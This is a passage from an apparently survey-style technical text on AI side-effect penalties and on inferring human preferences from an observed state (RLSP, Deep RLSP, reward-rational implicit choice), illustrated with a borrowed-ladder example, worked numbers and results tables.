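| Sell the borrowed ladder | yes → no | yes → yes | 1 |
| Return the borrowed ladder | yes → no | yes → no | 2 |
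| Borrow a ladder | no → yes | no → yes | 2 |

The household still owes the ladder after selling it, so the two sales now look alike, and returning the ladder counts as a bigger change than selling it.

The new feature is more useful when combined with a measure of what the agent can still achieve. We use just two goals, having no debt and having a debt, with γ = 0.9 as before. We assume that the neighbour would lend the ladder again and would not accept anything else in its place.

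| Situation | Reach "no debt" | Reach "debt" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ladder in the shed and owed | 0.9 | 1 |
| Borrowed ladder sold | 0 | 1 |

Selling the borrowed ladder reduces the chance of settling the debt from 0.9 to 0, which adds an average of 0.45 to the penalty. Selling the household's own ladder adds nothing, so the measure now distinguishes the two sales. But returning a ladder and borrowing one each add 0.05, because each makes one of the goals slightly harder to reach. If gains count as well as losses, each adds 0.1. Either way, the measure treats settling a debt and creating one as equally large changes.

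Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a designer could give some states more weight than others and learn the weights from human feedback. If all the weight were on "no debt" and only losses counted, the agent would be penalized for borrowing something but not for returning it. This preference for settled debts would come from the weights rather than from the idea of impact.

Even with the right weights, the penalty can't make the robot act. Under either inaction baseline, a robot that does nothing is always in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero whatever features the state contains. The 2018 paper describes a similar difficulty with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at the wheel leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for other damage that the crash would have caused anyway. A better baseline would be following the road. For the ladder, a better baseline would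 be keeping the household's promises, but the designer would need a record of those promises to compute it.

A baseline could also be what a person would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. If a designer used this as a baseline for impact, letting the deadline pass would count as a departure if the household would have returned the ladder by Friday. A forgetful household would make the baseline worse, because missing the deadline might then not count as a departure.

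### Tasks that someone may want later

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues treats side effects as a problem because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a future task drawn at random from all possible goal states. This reward alone would give the agent a reason to save the sushi for later, so it gets full credit for any task it could complete at least as quickly as an agent that had done nothing. In a deterministic world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

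The researchers tested the method in five grid worlds. Where they could compute the extra reward exactly, agents avoided all the side effects and left the sushi alone. In the largest world, where they had to estimate it with a neural network, agents averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the extra reward.

If the goal states describe only the shed, selling the borrowed ladder has the same measured impact as selling the other one, because each sale prevents the same number of future tasks. These tasks are also the agent's own, although it is the neighbour who needs the borrowed ladder next week.

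### Other people's plans

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for what others can achieve after it has finished. When it reaches a final state s′, it receives its own reward plus

γ × α × the expected value of V(s′)

V is the total reward someone else can expect from that state, and the agent averages over its guesses about V. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much the other's reward counts.

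In one of their experiments, which resembles the ladder, two agents each have to make a box in a factory with only one key. Each loses a point per step, and the second loses 100 more if it never gets the key. In this version the agents act at the same time, so the first receives a share of the second's rewards as they occur.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
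|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second agent 90 points, so it returns the key once the weight exceeds 1/90.

Unlike a penalty on change, this approach gives a robot a positive reason to return a borrowed ladder. But the reason is that the neighbour would benefit, not that he lent it. If having the ladder is worth 2 to the lender and 3 to another neighbour, a robot that cares equally about both will wrongly take it to the other neighbour, as one would expect from Ross's objection to the theory of greatest good. It might also give away the household's own ladder.

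Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that removes the incentive to do favours by capping V(s′) at its value in the starting state. The agent can then lose reward by leaving someone worse off, but gains none by leaving them better off. If a robot starts on Tuesday, returning the ladder leaves the neighbour better off than he was at the start, so this counts as a favour and earns no reward.

### What people believe

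An action can also harm someone by making their beliefs false. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the considerate agent to people who can't see everything. Such a person's next action depends on what they have observed, so their expected reward becomes V(h, s), where h is the history of their observations and actions. The robot's reward then depends on the whole sequence of states and actions that produced h.

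In their experiments, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and a person then uses the kitchen without having seen what the robot did. The researchers compared their method with a robot that ignores the person and one that assumes the person can see everything. The table shows the extra reward the person lost because of the robot:

| Situation | Person's limited view considered | Person ignored | Person assumed to see everything |
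|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | Can't finish | 0 |
| Robot may knock over a "wet floor" sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The considerate robot put everything back where the person expected it, which took four extra steps. However, the researchers wrote the person's possible plans by hand, including the belief that things were still in their old places. Since the person saw none of the robot's work, the experiments also did not need the version of the reward that depends on the whole history.

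Such a robot would account for the neighbour's belief that his ladder is safe in the shed. If he plans to fetch it on Friday, a secret sale wastes his trip and lowers his expected reward. But as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge, their method penalises only the losses that follow from false beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. If the neighbour has forgotten the loan and will never look for the ladder, the method may not penalise the sale.

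### Beyond grid worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended attainable utility to larger simulations using only one randomly generated reward function. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still argues that impact measures remain limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state. Even in a small shed, a loan made before the robot arrived is a hard case for these measures, because the robot did not see it being made.

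*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility by allowing any scoring function in place of the agent's expected rewards. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A designer could include a score for kept promises, but the guarantee would cover only what the score detects.

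*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes by language-model agents during evaluation, not training. Its experiments addressed training. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant on test tasks where this was unclear.

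## Inferring preferences from the state people left behind

An impact measure penalises a robot's changes to the world whether or not anyone liked the world as it was. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, which is why leaving things alone is often a good default. Suppose Alice has been crossing a room for weeks, and a vase in the middle of it is still intact. A robot that arrives today never saw her walk around the vase, but it can infer that she did, and that she probably cares about it.

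The argument depends on what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019) that she would have broken the vase by now if she had wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over at some point if she hadn't cared. The robot learns much less from dust on the vase, since dust settles whatever Alice wants. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it down because someone must have built it and wouldn't have put in that much effort without caring about the result.

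Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It takes a single observed state and searches for the reward function that best explains how people could have produced it.

### From one state to a reward

RLSP assumes that Alice's reward in each state is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

One feature might be the number of broken vases, and another whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The designer chooses the features, and RLSP estimates their weights, θ. The robot also needs the transition function, the number of steps T for which Alice acted before it arrived, and either her starting state or a probability for each possible starting state. The robot finds state s₀ when it arrives, so Alice's first state is s₋T.

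Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a version that no computer could run on any sizeable problem. It would go through every possible reward function, simulate everything Alice might have done under each, and keep the functions that could have led to s₀. RLSP reaches a similar result in three steps.

The first step is a model of how Alice chooses. People make mistakes, so the model gives every action some probability and gives better actions more:

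π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) is the value to Alice of taking action a in state s, including what she can expect afterwards. If one action is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 0, she takes the better one with probability 0.88. If the values are 0.1 and 0, the probability falls to 0.52. Alice therefore rarely makes mistakes that matter a lot to her, but chooses almost at random between options she values about equally. Q also depends on how many steps remain, because Alice plans only until the robot arrives.

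The second step gives the probability of a complete past, τ, which is a sequence of states and actions from s₋T to s₀. It is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each choice and each resulting transition:

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Earlier methods of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, stop here because they have watched the person act. RLSP has only the last state, so the third step adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

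p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every past τ that ends in s₀

RLSP then searches for the weights that maximize this sum, adjusted for how plausible the weights were beforehand.

### A vase and five chances to break it

A simplified case shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose that at each step Alice either breaks the vase or leaves it alone, and that each choice is independent of the others. Leaving it is worth 0 and breaking it is worth *w*, so she leaves it with probability 1/(1 + eʷ). The robot considers three values of *w* and starts with equal belief in each:

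| Weight on breaking, *w* | Chance of an intact vase after 1 step | Belief after 1 step | Chance of an intact vase after 5 steps | Belief after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (she wants it intact) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0 (she doesn't care) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| +2 (she wants it broken) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | less than 0.01 |

After one step, the robot's belief in −2 is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12), or 0.59. Each further step multiplies the odds of −2 against +2 by about 7.4, but the odds of −2 against 0 by only about 1.8. The robot can therefore soon rule out that Alice wants the vase broken, but it needs more steps to rule out that she is indifferent.

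Assuming that Alice's choices are independent may make the evidence look stronger than it is. If she takes the same route every day out of habit, and the route happens to miss the vase, the robot learns little more from five days of walking than from one. The full model also differs from this case because Alice can look ahead. A vase broken at the first step stays broken at all the later ones, so an early accident is worse for her than a late one.

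### How the algorithm adjusts the weights

RLSP starts with a guess at the weights, works out which small change would most increase the probability of the observed state, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ), over every past τ that ends in s₀

For each possible past, the last term is the change that would be right if Alice had lived through it. RLSP averages these changes, and each past counts in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights.

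The change for a single past is itself a sum over Alice's steps. Let Fₜ(s) be the total of each feature that Alice can expect to accumulate from state s at step t until the robot arrives. Each step then contributes

f(sₜ) + E[Fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)] − Fₜ(sₜ)

The first two terms are the totals Alice could expect after her action, and the last is what she could expect before choosing it. In the simplified vase case with *w* = 0, the expected number of breakages at each step is 0.5 before she chooses and 0 once she has left the vase alone. Five steps contribute 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5, so the weight on breaking should go down.

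The expectation E in the formula keeps RLSP from attributing the effects of luck to Alice's preferences. If Alice carries the vase across a wet floor and happens not to slip, the formula uses the average result of carrying it across a wet floor. Shah and colleagues derived this exact form because an earlier approximation relied on many demonstrations, over which good and bad luck would even out, while RLSP has only one observed state.

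In the vase example, the weight on breaking would fall for ever without a prior, because a more negative weight always makes an intact vase a little more likely. Shah and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian prior, which favours weights near zero. When the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at −0.40 after one step and −1.18 after five.

The averaging matters when different pasts lead to the same state. Suppose Alice came in by either the front door or the back door, with equal probability. From the front door she has five chances to break the vase, and from the back door she has none. If *w* = 0, the vase stays intact with probability 0.03 if she used the front door and 1 if she used the back door, so the front-door past gets 3% of the weight and the average change is only −0.08. If *w* = −2, the front-door past gets 35% of the weight and the average change is −0.21. As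 RLSP's estimate of how careful Alice is increases, the front-door past becomes more plausible.

### Avoiding a list of every past

If Alice can do five things at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. RLSP avoids listing them by *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Each update of the weights takes two passes through time:

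1. Working backwards from the robot's arrival, RLSP computes Alice's choice probabilities and the expected totals Fₜ(s) for every state and step.
2. Working forwards from the start, it computes the probability p(sₜ) that Alice is in each state at each step, and a running total Gₜ(sₜ) of the changes from all the pasts that reach that state, each multiplied by its probability.

Let g(sₜ, aₜ) stand for the contribution of a single step given above. The running total follows the rule

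Gₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) = Σ Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ) [p(sₜ) g(sₜ, aₜ) + Gₜ(sₜ)]

where the sum is over all states and actions at step t, and the total starts at zero. At the end, G₀(s₀)/p(s₀) is the gradient. In a world with 100 states, five actions and no randomness, the forward pass makes 500 small calculations per step, or 10,000 for 20 steps.

Two pasts that bring Alice to the same state at the same step can share one entry because her later choices depend only on that state. This shortcut relies on the Markov property, which also limits the motives RLSP can attribute to her. Someone who carries a ladder back next door because she promised to is acting on a history-dependent fact, and her behaviour doesn't fit the model unless the designer puts the promise into the state.

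Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that draws samples of the weights in proportion to their probability. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not test it further. But it shows how uncertain the weights are, which a robot could use to decide when to ask Alice.

### Five small worlds

A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would usually do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the state the robot found, so that state tends to get the highest reward. To test whether the inferred reward is useful, Shah and colleagues gave the robot a task whose reward left out something Alice wanted, and added the two rewards together:

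final reward = inferred reward + λ × task reward

λ sets how much weight the task gets. The researchers designed five grid worlds and, for each, chose Alice's starting state and the state in which the robot found the world. They compared RLSP with a robot that used the task reward alone, one with a penalty for any departure from the features of s₀, and one with relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. In these first tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

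| World | Task reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete task reward | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
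| Batteries, incomplete task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first world, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route leads over a vase. All three methods that add to the task reward avoid breaking the vase. The second world adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty treats the train's position as a feature that should stay the same, so the robot immediately breaks the train to stop it moving. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because a preference for one position would not help explain the observed state.

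The apple world has no task reward. The robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples in the basket, and picks more. Neither penalty can succeed here, since a robot that is only penalised has no reason to act. The result shows that a state can contain evidence about tasks as well as prohibitions, but it doesn't show that RLSP is a better way to prevent side effects.

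In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. The world started with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train still running. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as damage. RLSP instead infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivers the battery even when the task reward covers only the door.

RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes having batteries around. She could keep the train running only by using up a battery, so the observed state is weak evidence about whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries. The mistake is harmless in this world because both preferences lead to the same action. In a house with a smoke alarm, a robot trying to reduce the number of batteries might throw away the spares.

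The tests support the idea, but they differ greatly from a real household. The researchers built the worlds to show RLSP's strengths and weaknesses, and they tuned λ for every method. This tuning makes the comparison fair, but it requires knowing what Alice really wants, which a robot in a new house would not know.

### The vase that Alice never passed

The last world in the table has its vase on the robot's route but far from Alice's. RLSP is given her starting position, the bottom left corner, and no sensible path from there to her goal goes near the vase. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gives the vase a weight close to zero, and the robot walks over it.

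The other methods avoid the vase because they don't use Alice's behaviour. RLSP also succeeds if the robot doesn't know where Alice started and treats every starting state as equally likely. Some possible pasts then begin at the purple door, where the shortest way to her goal runs over the vase. If she started there, the intact vase is evidence that she avoids breaking vases.

The front-door example follows the same pattern. As before, the robot starts with equal belief in the weights −2, 0 and +2:

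| What the robot knows about Alice's start | Belief that she wants the vase intact |
|---|---|
| She came in by the front door and had five chances to break it | 0.94 |
| She came in by either door, with equal probability | 0.43 |
| She came in by the back door and never passed it | 0.33 |

If the robot is uncertain about the starting state, it gains weak evidence in the last case, where it had none, but its strong evidence in the first case becomes weaker. Shah and colleagues found both effects. When RLSP assumed that every starting state was equally likely, it avoided breaking the far vase, but it learned a smaller penalty for breaking the vase in the first case. That penalty was still large enough to change the robot's route.

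In a sense, the robot is right about the far vase only by luck. Alice started in the corner, so her behaviour contains no evidence about that vase. The robot spares it because it considers pasts that never happened. This approach is still sensible if people who walk past vases generally avoid breaking them.

Running RLSP without the starting state also corrected an error. When RLSP was given Alice's starting state in the first world, it inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because she could have taken only a few routes and most of them crossed a carpet. Without the starting state, many more routes were possible, and the weight on carpets fell to nearly zero. In the apple world, the weight on picking apples became smaller because the basket might already have held an apple or two, but the robot still picked apples. The robot also kept the train supplied in both versions of the battery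 world.

A ladder in a shed also gives different evidence under the two assumptions. If the robot knows that the shed was empty a week ago, it can infer that somebody made the effort to put the ladder there. If the ladder may have been there for years, its position is weaker evidence that anyone wants it there now.

### When the robot misjudges how long Alice was there

RLSP also requires the number of steps T that Alice has been acting, which a robot may have to guess. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed T while treating every starting state as equally likely. When the starting state was known and T was wrong, RLSP often detected that no sequence of T steps could connect the starting state to the observed one.

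If the assumed time is too short, RLSP learns little, because one or two actions could be the beginning of almost any plan. If the assumed time is too long, the effect depends on whether the preference is a prohibition or a task. A vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it than one that has survived ten, but collecting only two apples in 100 steps implies that she didn't want apples very much.

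The simplified model gives some numbers. At each step, Alice either picks an apple or doesn't, and independently either breaks the vase or doesn't. The robot finds an intact vase and two apples, and the prior is the Gaussian used earlier, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable weights are:

| Assumed number of steps | Weight on breaking the vase | Weight on picking an apple |
|---|---|---|
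| 3 | −0.88 | +0.29 |
| 10 | −1.63 | −0.90 |
| 100 | −3.36 | −2.95 |

If Alice had three steps and picked an apple in two of them, she seems to like picking apples. A robot that wrongly assumes she had ten steps concludes from the same two apples that she would rather not pick them. Assuming more steps only strengthens the robot's inference that it should not break the vase.

The battery world caused a different problem. If Alice had 100 steps, the observed state makes sense only if she waited until the 98th to put a battery in the train, and hardly any reward function would explain that wait. RLSP performed worse in this case, but Shah and colleagues report that even a badly wrong T reduced its performance only to about the level of using the task reward alone. They warn that this may not hold outside grid worlds, where people follow longer plans and a robot may arrive in the middle of one.

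RLSP makes this danger worse by assuming that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes having cardboard boxes in her living room. Similarly, if a household borrowed a ladder on Monday and means to return it on Friday, a robot using RLSP that arrives on Wednesday would treat the ladder's position in the shed as the result the household was aiming for.

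### When the task and the inferred reward conflict

People usually give a robot a task because they want something to change, but the inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". If Alice tells the robot to tidy her messy room, the mess counts as evidence that she doesn't want it tidied.

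When the two rewards are added, the robot's behaviour depends on λ, the weight on the task reward. Suppose RLSP gives a broken vase a weight of −1.2, and a short cut over the vase earns 0.5 in task reward. With λ = 1, the short cut has a net reward of −0.7, so the robot goes around. With λ = 3, the net reward is 0.3, so the robot takes the short cut and breaks the vase. Shah and colleagues also tried centring RLSP's prior on the task reward, which amounts to assuming that Alice wants roughly what she asked for. The two methods performed about equally well, with some sign that adding was more robust. Changing the prior doesn't remove the conflict, because Alice's instruction predictably differs from what she has already arranged.

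One proposed solution is to divide the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, and the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would adopt only the conditions, so it wouldn't pick apples when Alice had asked it to do something else. Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should take up tasks nobody gave it. A single state doesn't show which parts of the reward are task and which are conditions, but a place shared by several people might. Their tasks differ, but most of them avoid breaking things, so what their behaviour has in common is more likely to be a condition than a task.

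Dividing conditions from finished tasks could lead to either of two mistakes with a borrowed ladder. A robot that treats keeping the ladder in the shed as a condition will resist an instruction to return it to the neighbour, while one that treats this as part of a finished task may consider it acceptable to sell the ladder.

The robot can also ask. In the dissertation, the robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. It forms an initial belief about that reward from the state, and can revise that belief through later interaction with the human. An intact vase would then make the robot cautious until Alice told it that she had been meaning to throw the vase away.

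### What RLSP takes for granted

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, and their method depends most on two of them. The first is that the robot knows how the world behaves. It needs this knowledge to work out that a broken vase doesn't repair itself and that apples don't end up in baskets on their own. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself might conclude from a dusty vase that Alice wants it dusty. The robot can't learn these rules from a single state, so it would have to learn them while acting. Later work replaces the known rules with learned models that simulate backwards from the observed state.

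The other assumption is that somebody has chosen suitable features. If the reward could be any function of the state, the function that best explained the observed state would give that state a high reward and every other state none. The robot couldn't use such a function to work out which changes matter. Basing the reward on a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases, rules this function out but also limits what RLSP can learn. Without a feature for who owns the ladder, RLSP can't put any weight on ownership, however clear the evidence is.

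RLSP also finds only preferences that people's actions have helped satisfy. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but people didn't put it there, and human activity has if anything worked against it. RLSP would therefore not infer that people want to breathe. Shah and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant for household robots but possibly serious for more capable systems.

RLSP also models only one person, Alice. A hall thermostat set to 19 degrees may reflect a compromise between someone who wants 17 and someone who wants 21. RLSP would attribute to Alice a preference for 19 that nobody in the house has.

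Robots that tidy rooms use a less ambitious form of the same idea. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) places new objects using both the arrangement it finds on arrival and earlier observations of the user arranging things, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the past from the final state alone. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes similar methods for learning where people like to keep their belongings, and lists ownership and the social norms that go with it as a separate kind of knowledge.

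### The state as an implicit choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the observed state as one of many kinds of human behaviour that reveal what someone wants. When Alice compares two plans, corrects a robot's arm or switches the robot off, she chooses one option from a set, even if nobody has listed the options for her. A model of such a choice needs the set of options and a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option into courses of events that a reward function can score. The probability that Alice chooses option c is then proportional to

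exp(β × the average reward of the events in ψ(c))

where a higher β means that she chooses more reliably.

For an observed state, the options are all the states in which Alice could have left the world. The grounding function maps a state to all the pasts that end in it, weighted equally. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a clean carpet lies beside a paved path. Alice could have dirtied the carpet by walking across it, so by leaving it clean she has in effect chosen a clean carpet.

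This is close to RLSP but not the same. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the different pasts, while the implicit-choice model averages their rewards first and then turns the average into a probability. As an invented example, suppose the carpet stays clean if Alice takes the path, which has a total reward of 4, or if she makes a long detour through a muddy garden, which has −4. It gets dirty if she walks across it, which has 1. With β = 1, the two models give:

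| Model | Score for a clean carpet | Score for a dirty carpet | Chance of a clean carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSP | e⁴ + e⁻⁴ = 54.6 | e¹ = 2.7 | 0.95 |
| Implicit choice | e⁰ = 1 | e¹ = 2.7 | 0.27 |

Alice would almost never take the muddy detour, so RLSP gives it almost no weight. The implicit-choice model gives the detour as much weight as the path, which brings the average down to zero. RLSP's answer is more plausible here because Alice chooses a route, and the state of the carpet is only a result of that choice. The implicit-choice model fits better when someone aims directly at a final state, such as a row of shoes lined up by the door.

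Under the implicit-choice model, the robot can combine an observed state with other evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided each piece of evidence depends only on Alice's reward. In the vase example, one step with an intact vase raised the robot's belief that Alice wants it intact to 0.59. Suppose the robot then heads for the vase and Alice switches the robot off. She has chosen between stopping the robot, worth 0, and letting it break the vase, worth *w*. This is the same choice as in the earlier step, so the belief rises to 0.75.

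Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about which options a person had when those options are left implicit. Suppose Alice's walls are brown and her landlord forbids her to repaint. A robot that counts repainting among her options will wrongly take the walls as evidence that she likes brown. The robot can't correct this mistake by looking at the walls. It would have to know what the lease allows, and Alice agreed to the lease before the robot arrived.

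## Simulating the past with learned models, and what traces cannot settle

RLSP's two passes through time visit every state the world could be in, so the method works only where a computer can list them all. A room with 20 objects that can each be in ten places has 10²⁰ arrangements. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces the lists with neural networks and samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state.

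### Stepping backwards from one state

A forward simulation needs a policy, which chooses an action in each state, and a transition function, which gives the next state. A backward simulation needs the reverse of both. The *inverse policy* takes a state and gives probabilities for the action that led to it. The *inverse dynamics* take that state and action and give the state before. If a ladder stands in the shed, the inverse policy may suggest that Alice has just put it down, and the inverse dynamics then put it in her hands one step earlier. Repeating this T times produces one possible past, with probability

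p(past | s₀) = Π p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁) × p(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Deep RLSP then improves its guess at Alice's reward in three steps:

1. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features of the states along the way.
2. It simulates forwards from the point where the backward simulation ended, using a policy that suits the current guess, and adds up the features again.
3. It changes each feature's weight in proportion to the first total minus the second.

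Suppose the only feature is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, and T is 3. The robot finds the vase intact. Broken vases don't mend themselves, so the vase is intact in all four states of every simulated past, and the feature total is 4. With a weight of zero, the forward policy is equally likely to break an intact vase or leave it at each step, so its average total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. The difference is 2.125, so the weight rises. Once the policy breaks the vase only one time in ten at each step, its average total is 3.44 and the difference is 0.56, and learning continues until the totals are equal.

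Lindner and colleagues trained the forward policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policies keep some randomness, as the model of Alice in RLSP does. They ran this policy in an ordinary simulator and trained the inverse policy to predict each action from the state that followed it. They trained the inverse dynamics model mainly on episodes of random movement. Deep RLSP therefore still requires a forward simulator. When the researchers tried to learn the simulator too, the resulting rewards and policies failed in the real environment.

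Deep RLSP also drops the exact algorithm's correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation and averages zero over ordinary trajectories. The correction may not average zero over pasts that all end in one observed state, because some of them may have needed good luck to get there. Dropping it could therefore bias the weights in a very random world, but the simulated bodies in the paper's experiments move almost deterministically.

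### Why the reward stays linear and the horizon grows

The features come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode each state as a list of numbers, 30 in this case, from which it can reconstruct the state. One could instead train a single network to turn states directly into rewards. But such a network could simply reward the observed state and no other, which is the problem that made RLSP rely on a short list of features. Deep RLSP therefore learns the features from separate data and uses the observed state only to set their weights:

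r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ₃₀φ₃₀(s)

The horizon, T, starts at 1 and increases by one whenever the difference between the two totals is small, or after ten updates, until it reaches 10. Short simulations are easier to match and vary less, so the early updates are more reliable. The inverse dynamics also make small errors that compound. If each step back multiplied an error by 1.2, the error would be six times as large after ten steps and 237 times as large after thirty. Lindner and colleagues tried horizons of up to 30 and got worse results. In their simulations, ten steps cover less than a second of movement.

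The exact algorithm required the length of time Alice had been acting as an input, and a wrong value could lead to wrong inferences. Deep RLSP avoids this problem because its inverse models are trained on many kinds of movement, not only on journeys of T steps that begin where Alice began. But it ignores anything the robot may know about the starting state. In the paper's example, Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, and the right guess about her flight depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. The method could also infer a past in which nothing happened and learn a policy that does nothing, though this did not occur in the tests.

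### Results on simulated bodies

Given the same hand-chosen features, Deep RLSP recovered the right behaviour in every grid world where RLSP had done so. For the larger tests, Lindner and colleagues used a cart that balances a pole, a running "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained an expert on the true reward, gave Deep RLSP a few states from the expert's behaviour, trained a new policy on the reward it inferred, and scored that policy on the true reward.

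They compared this with three simpler methods. Averaging uses the average features of the observed states as the weights, without simulating any past. Waypoints rewards the agent for being close to any one of the observed states. GAIL, an established imitation method, trains a policy until a second network can't tell its steps from the expert's, and it received the expert's actions as well as states. The table gives average scores over three runs with ten observed states (ten transitions for GAIL), with standard errors in brackets:

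| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Averaging | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1000 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13236 | 6917 (421) | 6245 (2352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13361 | 7917 (249) | 12829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3274 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
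| Hopper, a fall brings a penalty | 3363 | 2998 (62) | 3103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |

Deep RLSP earned about half the expert's score on the forward cheetah, and its lead over averaging on that task is well within the error. On the backward cheetah, averaging came within 4% of the expert's score, while Deep RLSP reached only 59% of it. The pole result is consistent with one success and two failures. Deep RLSP also had an advantage on that task, because its training data included an expert balancing the pole. On the first hopper task, Deep RLSP's policies hopped but often fell, which ended the episode. GAIL's policies scored higher by standing still or falling slowly.

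With a single observed state, Deep RLSP scored 4591 forwards and 5730 backwards on the cheetah, while averaging scored 6466 and 12443. Averaging probably does well because these states include each joint's speed as well as its position, so an agent that keeps its state similar to the observed one keeps running. A photograph of a shed contains no such information because nothing in it is moving.

Simulating the past made more difference with unusual movements. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forwards, though it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. Neither averaging nor waypoints produced anything like the original movement. GAIL, given one transition, balanced on the front leg and head and hardly moved. For a jumping movement, Deep RLSP learned only erratic hops from one state and needed 50 states to match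 the original fairly closely. The researchers judged these results by watching videos because their attempt at a numerical comparison was inconclusive.

They also found that the inferred rewards for these movements worked better when the agent did not optimise them too hard. Policies trained for longer on the balancing reward tended to fall over or do forward flips. A household robot that optimised an inferred reward thoroughly might similarly behave very differently from how people wanted.

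### Robots that learn from arrangements

Trained simulated experts produced the observed states in these tests. More recent studies of household robots use arrangements made by real people, and some infer preferences without simulating how the arrangements came about.

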